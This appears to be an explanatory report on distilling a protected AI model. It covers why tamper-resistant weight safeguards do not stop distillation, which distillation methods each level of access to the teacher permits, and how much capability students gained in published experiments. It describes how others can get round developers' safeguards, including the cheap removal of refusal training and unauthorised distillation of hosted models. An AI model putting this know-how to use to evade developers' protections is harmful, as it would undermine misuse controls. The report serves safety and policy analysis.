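# Distilling a Protected AI Model: How Much Capability Transfers and What Limits It

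## What is distillation, and why do weight safeguards not stop it?

Distillation means putting questions to an existing AI model, the teacher, and training a second model, the student, on the answers. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. Some developers who publish their models try to make them hard to convert to weapons work or other forbidden uses. Distillation gets around this protection, which is built into the published model, because it leaves that model unchanged and trains a different one.

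### Weights, and who holds them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small modern model can have several billion of them. Before producing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the examples.

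Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and pipeline. The weights of a hosted model stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users query the model through a website or a programming interface (API).

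A developer can release a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot recall the copies once the weights are public. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights last.

### Where distillation comes from

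The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They wanted to train a very large model, or many models together, and then transfer the result to a model small enough to serve many users. They thought people found this hard to picture because they equated a model's knowledge with the values of its weights. Hinton and colleagues proposed a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A different model with different weights can learn the same mapping.

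Their first test used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the small network to also match the probabilities that the large one gave to each digit cut its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After one correction to its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

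Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended distillation to generated text. They had a large translation model translate the sentences in its training set, then trained a smaller model on those translations as if they were ordinary data. The student ran ten times faster than the teacher and lost little quality. More important here, the student learned from finished sentences, without the teacher's probabilities. Distillation that uses only the teacher's text is now called black-box distillation.

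Most distillation today is ordinary engineering. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google distilled Gemma 3 from a larger teacher and Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from a big one, while DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine several specialised teachers in one student. Outsiders also distil models with permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3.

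Distillation is disputed when someone does it without the provider's permission, breaking its terms or access rules. US officials call this "adversarial distillation", but CNAS uses that phrase only for extraction that serves a foreign adversary.

### How developers protect a model

A weight safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into a model's weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. This leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning goes further and tries to remove a capability from the model.

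Further fine-tuning can undo both, and tamper-resistant training tries to prevent that. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model still performs poorly on the forbidden subject. A second training goal is to preserve the model's general abilities.

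Data filtering works earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of the text the model first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering single tokens instead of whole documents.

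A company that hosts a model can also put protections around it, usually smaller models that screen questions and answers. These protections work only while the company runs the system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as valuable to release alongside an open-weight model but trivial for its users to disable. Tse and colleagues still see some use in them against accidents and unskilled misuse. To stop determined users, the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on safeguards built into the weights.

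### What tamper resistance measures

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a weight safeguard withstands before the blocked capability returns. In the formal definition by Tamirisa and colleagues, an attacker with a limited computing budget changes the safeguarded weights θ into new weights θ′. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if θ′ still scores well on a safety test across a broad range of strong attacks. When the safeguard is meant to block a subject, the safety score is the model's error rate on questions about that subject, so a higher error rate is better.

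The definition also requires the protected model to keep a high score on a test of general ability. Otherwise, a developer could achieve perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise.

Researchers usually report resistance as a number of fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as long as models the team had protected after training. The team still calls this "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and the team suspected that good training data would be harder to get than computing time.

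Developers' own estimates of how well their defences resist tampering also tend to be too high. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside tests showed the best methods resisting several hundred training steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. For every model, they found at least one modification that removed most refusals and left general ability largely intact.

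### Why the measure does not cover distillation

Suppose a developer released a model whose safeguard survived a million steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, θ, but distillation leaves them unchanged. Someone distilling the model runs it as released, or sends queries to a company that runs it, and keeps the answers. They then train another model, with weights φ, until its answers resemble the teacher's. The safeguard's resistance to fine-tuning is irrelevant because this training changes only φ, which the teacher's developer did not create or safeguard.

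The student needs only the teacher's outputs, and the developer cannot simply make those bad, because the second half of Tamirisa and colleagues' definition of tamper resistance requires the protected model to stay good at everything permitted. The good answers that users want to permitted questions are also good training material. A safeguard that kept the model useful while preventing a student from learning from its answers would have to do something that tamper resistance does not require.

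The student's owner can then fine-tune it for a forbidden purpose without having to overcome the teacher's resistance to fine-tuning. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's Claude models, warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning, but the reasoning holds regardless, because distillation does not copy the teacher's resistance to fine-tuning into the student. The student may well learn some of the teacher's habit of refusing, though, from the answers it trains on.

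Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing power that the original training took, because anyone able to do so could train an unprotected model from scratch. Distillation weakens that assumption. The student can start as an existing open-weight model, whose basic training somebody else has paid for, and the teacher's answers supply some of what it lacks, though how much has to be measured.

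Weight safeguards still affect distillation by limiting the answers the teacher gives. A student model gets only a refusal when the teacher refuses a question, and it can learn little about a subject the teacher never learned. However, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites work by Kaunismaa and colleagues for the possibility that a safeguarded model's outputs can themselves be used to train harmful capabilities. Distillation is also worthwhile only if the teacher is better than the models a person could already modify freely, and the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that many such modifiable models exist.

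Research on weight safeguards has mostly not examined distillation. Hossain and colleagues define tampering as a change to a model's weights or internal representations, and none of their nine attacks is distillation. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the changes known to weaken a model's safety, but note that nobody had yet studied it adversarially together with tamper-resistant methods. Tse and colleagues want developers to include it in worst-case testing before they release weights.

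The omission matters for international agreements. Some proposals would have developers harden civilian models before release, so that converting them to military use takes more resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a "shared international interest" and gives priority to data filtering and tamper-resistant unlearning. It is a scientific document and does not bind governments. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, also asks developers to embed safeguards in open-weight models against malicious repurposing.

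The value of such a rule depends on the cheapest way around it. If, for illustration, hardening raised the cost of converting the released weights to $5 million, and distilling them into an adequate student cost $200,000, the rule would have imposed a cost of $200,000. Other measures restrict access instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that agreements against the spread of dangerous AI might include export controls, security requirements and restrictions on open release. Restricting release affects distillation because it determines whether people can run the teacher privately.

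### Open-weight and hosted teachers

With an open-weight teacher, users run the model on their own or rented machines. They can ask as many questions as their hardware allows, and they see the logits for every token as well as the text. The developer cannot monitor this use, close an account or block an answer, so the only refusals are those built into the model. The main limit is expense. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run, which for now favours well-funded users.

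Every question to a hosted teacher passes through the provider's servers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes someone distilling a model by their query budget, their data budget and how they interact with the API. The provider can partly control the number of queries and the interaction. It can refuse questions, limit the number of answers, alter the answers or return text without probabilities. CNAS notes that US companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, but that distillation bypasses those defences because it never needs the weights.

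According to CNAS, a developer that serves its own model can see the content of the prompts, the identity behind the account, the origin of the traffic and the pattern of use over time. The developer sees less when a cloud company serves the model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. A developer that publishes the weights loses even this limited view, since anyone can then collect answers from a private copy.

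## How does a student model learn from a teacher's answers?

Training adjusts the student's weights until its output resembles the teacher's. Some training methods need more access to the teacher than others. The probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token carry the most information. Finished text carries less, but every hosted model returns it.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

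The original method trains the student to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is called the softmax. For token i, with logit zᵢ, it gives

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. For example, the probabilities of three tokens might go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1 to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2.

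Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature so that the student would learn more from the teacher's tiny probabilities, such as those from which their small network learned about 3s. At temperature 1, probabilities so close to zero barely affect training. For one image of a 2, their teacher might give a one-in-a-million chance that it is a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance that it is a 7. At temperature 20, which they used for digits, the 3 becomes half as likely as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third as likely. The student trains at the same temperature and uses temperature 1 afterwards.

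Training also needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that only three tokens could come next, and that the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then

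0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A training step moves the student's logits in proportion to p − q. It raises the first token's logit by 0.2 units and lowers the other two by 0.1 each, so every token gets an exact correction.

Someone who sees only the teacher's text gets a single token drawn from those probabilities, and the training step treats that token as the only right answer. Seven times in ten it is the first token, and the step raises that token's logit by 0.5 and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.2. One time in ten it is the third token, and the step raises that token's logit by 0.8, although the student already gives it a higher probability than the teacher does.

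Over many draws these steps average out to the exact correction. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, therefore describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But the estimate is noisy. Even a hundred draws from the same context would measure the 0.7 only to within about five percentage points, and in real text most contexts occur only once. Hinton and colleagues therefore expected a student that sees probabilities to need much less data.

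KL divergence is not symmetrical. Swapping the teacher and student in the example gives 0.092 instead of 0.085. The direction matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. The forward version, used above, penalises the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, so a small student spreads its probability thinly and sometimes produces text that the teacher never would. The reverse version penalises the student for writing text that the teacher would be unlikely to write, which makes its output safer and less varied. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the better direction depended on the task.

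Both versions need the teacher's logits, and the two models should also share a vocabulary. Matching becomes difficult when they split text into different tokens, as Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The APIs of the leading American models do not return the information this kind of distillation requires, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

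### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Most distillation from hosted models is therefore ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the examples. For a question x and a teacher's answer of L tokens y₁ … y_L, the loss is

−(1/L) Σₙ ln q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

the student's average surprise at each token the teacher wrote. A token that the student already expected contributes almost nothing, and one that it thought unlikely contributes a lot. Kim and Rush used this method for translation. DeepSeek later used it to pass on the reasoning of its R1 model to small Qwen and Llama models, by Hugging Face's account with nothing more than fine-tuning on R1's text.

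The method is simple, but each further improvement takes more training data than the last. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight model on 400,000 questions with answers from a reasoning model, and estimated that raising its score on a mathematics contest by another ten points would take about two million.

The loss also counts all surprise equally, whether it comes from the teacher's knowledge or from its wording. Ye and colleagues found that a student trained this way shared more short word sequences with its teacher than a student trained by their own method, yet wrote worse answers. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured the effect in models that operate a web browser. When a strong teacher corrected a small student's work, the corrections were several times more surprising to the student than its own text. Most of the surprise came from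 how the teacher phrased its reasoning, while the browser commands that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few per cent of the loss.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of teacher answers is off-policy training, meaning that the student learns from text it did not write. During training the student continues from text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own. One early mistake can put it in a situation that none of its examples covered, where it is more likely to make another.

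Suppose a student makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and then gets every later step wrong. An attempt of 100 steps will contain about 5 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if the student could recover at once. An attempt of 200 steps will contain about 19, nearly four times as many. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the general result, which comes from research on imitation in robotics and control. If the learner's error rate is ε on the teacher's own states, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT² in the worst case. A student that often recovers from its mistakes will do much better.

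On-policy distillation addresses the problem by having the student write the answer. The teacher then reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The penalty for each token is

ln q(token) − ln p(token).

In the three-token example, the student's penalty for the third token is ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The student gets a reward of 0.34 for the first token, because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Averaging over all three tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities, gives the reverse divergence of 0.092. The student now gets corrections in the positions it reaches, so its errors can grow linearly instead of quadratically, provided that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student learns how to do so.

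Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of this scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, treated the question as pure arithmetic and ignored the melting. The much larger teacher most heavily penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalised the final answer, which was wrong but predictable from the earlier text.

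In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on every token of the student's attempt, while reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt one score without showing where it went wrong. This explains much of the difference in training time. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, while reinforcement learning took 17,920. The distilled model also scored higher.

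Developers can mix off-policy training text with on-policy text, which the student writes itself. Agarwal and colleagues combine both in one loss, where λ is the fraction of the text that comes from the student. Training is fully off-policy at λ = 0 and fully on-policy at λ = 1.

The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. Hugging Face notes that the teachers in recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 are usually copies of the same base model, each trained further by reinforcement learning in one domain.

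On-policy distillation has its own weaknesses. The student gets scores only for tokens it writes, so it gets little direct help learning to produce a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes. Developers usually fine-tune the student on teacher text first, which makes it more likely to produce such tokens. The teacher can also give poor guidance on how to continue text it would never have written itself. Song and Zheng cite an experiment in which a teacher became less accurate at continuing a mathematical solution as the part written by the student grew longer.

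### Replacing logits with a judge, a rubric or an editor

This form of on-policy distillation needs a teacher that returns probabilities for text it did not write. Researchers have since found several ways to give a student feedback on its own attempts when the teacher returns only text.

Ye and colleagues train a third model, the judge, to score a teacher's answer higher than a student's answer to the same question. The judge's score is the student's reward, so the student improves by writing answers that are harder to distinguish from the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, all five students did better than they did after fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

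The judge has to keep learning along with the student. When the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Both models also needed initial training on teacher text. Without it, the judge could probably tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily at the start to give useful feedback.

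A single score gives little information about what is wrong with an answer. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model to compare several teacher answers with the student's current attempts and write a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. The strong model then checks each attempt against the criteria without being told which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets.

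In one example, a number theory problem has no solution because the expression in it is always odd. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but did not complete the proof, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. A judge giving one overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. Scoring with the rubric gave 0.77 and 0.23, which separated the two attempts much more clearly.

On competition mathematics, the rubric method did better than distillation with full access to the teacher's logits, even though logits contain more information. Both methods used the same teacher, student and training questions. To explain the result, Hong and colleagues tested how often each signal scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The rubric did so about 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, apparently because they favour fluent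 reasoning in the teacher's own style.

Contest problems have answers that are clearly right or wrong, so the result may not hold for open-ended work. The method also takes many more queries, because for each question the teacher writes four answers and a rubric and then grades eight attempts. Still, the result shows that withholding logits does not reliably keep a student behind.

In Ishmam and Marino's method, the student tries a web task, and when it fails, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and rewrites the work from there. The teacher imitates the student's writing style to reduce the surprise described above. The loss gives more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the corrected action more likely.

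### Why reasoning traces teach more than final answers

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a teacher's trace for a school problem about a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months and wants to know his total after nine years. The teacher counts three four-month periods in a year, multiplies to get 111,000 miles a year, and multiplies again to get 999,000. The trace shows each of these operations separately. A student that saw only "999,000" would have to work out which operations produced it, and many wrong procedures could give the right number by chance. A student trained on traces also learns to write out steps before it answers, which lets it use more computation on each question.

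Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, put this on a mathematical footing. They consider an unknown rule that adds one symbol at a time to a string, and the last of T symbols is the answer. A learner sees examples and must predict the answers to new questions. If it sees the full chain of symbols, the number of examples it needs is at most

(c/ε)(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

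where ε is now the error rate the learner will accept, δ is the chance of failing to reach it, and c depends only on the family of rules that the learner has to choose from. T does not appear, so longer reasoning takes no more examples. If the learner sees only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T, although for some families it hardly grows at all.

In simulations from *CoT Information* (2025), learners that saw the chain of thought needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples to reach the same accuracy than learners that did not. Both studies assume that the chain records exactly the steps that produced the answer, but a language model's written reasoning may leave steps out or include ones that did not matter.

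Reasoning traces are valuable enough that many providers now hide them or show only summaries. Allouah and colleagues point out that other outputs, including corrections of mistakes and the sequence of tools a model uses in a task, carry some of the same information.

### Other uses of a strong model

A developer can also use a strong model to prepare and supervise training, without having the student copy its answers. CNAS lists four uses of a teacher at different stages of training: producing synthetic data, producing reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading the student's attempts.

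In pre-training, the student learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. A strong teacher can write extra text for this collection and remove duplicates, errors and junk from the rest. In fine-tuning, the teacher supplies worked solutions and traces, and it can find subtle mistakes in solutions from other sources.

In reinforcement learning, the teacher model can write the problems and grade the student's attempts. Anthropic reports that some of the organisations distilling Claude were trying to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for such training. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can grade some harder tasks. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact.

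These uses build on one another because a better pre-trained model solves more problems during reinforcement learning, and its solutions can go into the text for the next round of pre-training.

Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly mundane work of this kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text. The grades and cleaned documents may contain little of the teacher's reasoning, so the teacher's influence on the student is harder to trace than when the student copies its answers.

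### What the student's developer still supplies

All the students in the recent language-model experiments above began as pre-trained models. Thinking Machines Lab considers pre-training very difficult to distil because it takes in so much information. In one of its experiments, the company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its internal documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score back to 83%. The model had learned the facts from the documents, and distillation mainly restored behaviour that it had partly lost. A developer without its own base model can start from an open-weight one.

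The base model also has to suit the teacher. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which stronger teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made it worse. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs harm a student unexpectedly, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

Buying answers from a hosted model lets a developer who is short of chips use the provider's computers to make training data. The developer still needs computing power to train the student. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which the student must do itself. The student must also generate its own attempts in on-policy distillation, but it needs far fewer of them.

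Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are software settings where the model can attempt tasks and have the results checked, such as a code repository with tests. A strong model can draft the tasks, but someone has to build the setting and make sure the model cannot cheat the checks. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

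### Which access permits which method

The table below assumes that access to logits includes scores for text that the student wrote. If an API returned probabilities only for the teacher's own answers, a developer could train the student to match those probabilities, but could not run on-policy distillation with token-by-token scores. A developer with the full weights could also train the teacher to teach better, for example by making it more reliable at continuing from a student's mistakes. That training changes the teacher's weights, so a tamper-resistant safeguard could become an obstacle again.

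| Access to the teacher | What it provides | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Final answers, grades, edited documents | Fine-tuning on answers; on-policy training with a judge, rubric or editor; writing tasks, cleaning data and grading attempts |
| Text with reasoning traces | The steps behind each answer | All of the above, and fine-tuning on the full reasoning |
| Logits | Probabilities for every possible token | All of the above, and matching the teacher's probabilities, off-policy or on-policy |
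| Full weights | The model's internal states and unlimited private use | All of the above, and matching internal states or adapting the teacher |

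## How much of the teacher's capability does the student gain?

A common measure is the gap recovered, which is the student's gain divided by the initial difference between teacher and student on the same test:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student scores 20% before distillation and 56% afterwards, and its teacher scores 80%, the student has recovered 36 points of the original 60-point gap, or 60%. A student that started at 50% and also finished at 56% would have recovered only 20% of its gap.

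In published experiments, students have gained from about 2% to more than 80% of the teacher's capability. They have gained most on mathematics and other reasoning tasks with clear answers, and least on factual knowledge. Larger students have usually ended closer to their teachers in capability.

### How the choice of test changes the figure

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this formula to students with under a billion weights that learned to summarise and label text. Distillation closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. The same training could therefore look like a success or a failure if only one of these figures were reported.

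The ratio also becomes unstable when the student's starting score is close to the teacher's. If the student starts at 78% and the teacher scores 80%, a one-point fluctuation in the student's final score changes the gap recovered by 50 percentage points. The ratio can exceed 100% if the student outscores the teacher. The researchers therefore reported the gain in points next to every ratio.

A third difficulty is that the formula credits the teacher with every improvement, including any the student could have made alone. A careful experiment needs a similar student that trains without the teacher as a control.

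### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known results come from the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these students trained on 800,000 samples and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and its Qwen students solved on four tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for US high-school students, and MATH is an easier set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. R1 has 671 billion weights. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

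| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
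| Qwen with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The last row is DeepSeek's control, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled model of the same size beat it on every test, closing 78% of the gap between the control and R1 on AIME and 43% on GPQA. This comparison is stricter than one with an untrained student because reinforcement learning had already improved the control.

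How much capability a small student appears to lose depends heavily on the test. The 1.5-billion-weight student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA it seems to have kept nearly half of R1's capability, but guessing scores 25% because each question has four options. The student scored 8.8 points above guessing, compared with 46.5 points for R1.

The same small student scored 28.9% on AIME, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored 9.3%. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the student scored 33.8%. Distillation had made the student good at contest mathematics without giving it comparable knowledge of science.

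The base model also mattered. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with less than half as many weights, but scored higher on GPQA, at 65.2%.

A student trained on far less data sometimes does as well as one trained on more. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 worked examples. At 32 billion weights, both students scored about 60% on GPQA, but on AIME the s1K student scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 83.3%. At 1.5 billion weights, DeepSeek's student was far ahead on all three tests, scoring 81.8% against 42.6% on MATH.

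The AIME figures in that comparison may be unreliable. They are consistent with a single pass through about 30 questions, where each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. The comparison also lists DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student at 36.7%, while DeepSeek reported 55.5%.

### Experiments with hosted teachers

DeepSeek owned both the teacher and its reasoning traces. Allouah and colleagues tested what an outsider could get from three commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). Their student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

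On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the student's accuracy rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% after training on the commercial models' traces. No teacher can score above 100%, so the student closed at least half of the gap between its original accuracy and its teacher's. A student trained only on questions and final answers reached 3.43%.

Training on the traces raised the student's accuracy on MATH from 1.01% to between 12% and 16%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 11.25%, so the traces added about one to five points. This student learned school arithmetic from the traces but little of the more advanced mathematics.

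The starting scores are suspiciously low. A model that solves fewer than 1% of school arithmetic problems is probably also failing to give its answers in the format the test expects, so part of the gain would come from learning that format. This is less of a concern on GSM8K than on MATH because of the control with final answers.

A stronger teacher would probably not have helped. Allouah and colleagues also trained the same student on traces from an open-weight teacher, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which scored 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH. The student reached 57% and 15%, about the same as with the commercial teachers. The student's small size and short training, on about 5,000 problems, seem to have limited its gains.

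Hong and colleagues used their rubric method to get much more from a text-only teacher on harder mathematics. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 student raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%. The student closed between 64% and 82% of the gap on four contest tests.

On GPQA the same method added 0.84 points, or 2% of the gap, even though the researchers had separate science questions for training. A student can practise writing out and checking a proof, but graduate-level science questions also require knowledge that a small model may not have.

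The training method made as much difference as the subject. When Hong and colleagues compared methods under matched conditions with an open-weight teacher, ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text recovered 4% of the gap, on-policy training with the teacher's logits recovered 42%, and the rubrics recovered 74%. An estimate of distillation risk based only on ordinary fine-tuning would have been far too low.

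These figures may still overstate what the student learned from its teacher. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers turned this mode off in their main tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be reasoning that the student could already do with this mode on.

Long tasks are harder to distil. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-step shopping, coding, research, general and visual tasks. The student could ask a stronger model for advice in plain language while it worked. It then learned to work without the advice, partly by comparing its unaided attempts with successful attempts in which it had asked for help.

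The 4-billion-weight student's average success rate rose from 45.3% to 59.8%, closing 41% of the gap to the teacher's 80.7%. A control student that learned from task rewards alone reached 54.2%, so only 5.6 points of the 14.5-point gain, or 16% of the gap, depended on the teacher.

The rubric method that had recovered 74% of the gap in contest mathematics recovered 12% on these tasks. The other earlier text-only methods also finished below the control. The improvement from advice carried over to software tests outside the training tasks but was small there. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks, the student's score rose from 11.2% to 16.5%.

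The table below applies the formula to the published scores.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Test | Before | After | Teacher's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | Open-weight, 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights | GSM8K | 0.8 | 57 | 87.2 | 65% |
| Allouah and colleagues | Open-weight, 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights | MATH | 1.0 | 15.2 | 61.8 | 23% |
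| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 billion weights | AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 72% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 billion weights | GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.5 | 78.7 | 2% |
| Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 billion weights | Five kinds of long task | 45.3 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 41% |
| Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 billion weights | Coding tasks only | 27.3 | 36.7 | 78.1 | 19% |

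These tests all cover subjects on which the teacher answers freely, so they do not measure how much a student learns of the skills a developer has withheld.

### What the scaling law predicts

These experiments each used a few teachers and students. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted one for distillation, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens of training text.

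They measured performance by cross-entropy, a model's average surprise at each token of real text it has not seen. Lower is better. If L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, the law gives the student's, L_S, as

L_S = L_T + g(L_T) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

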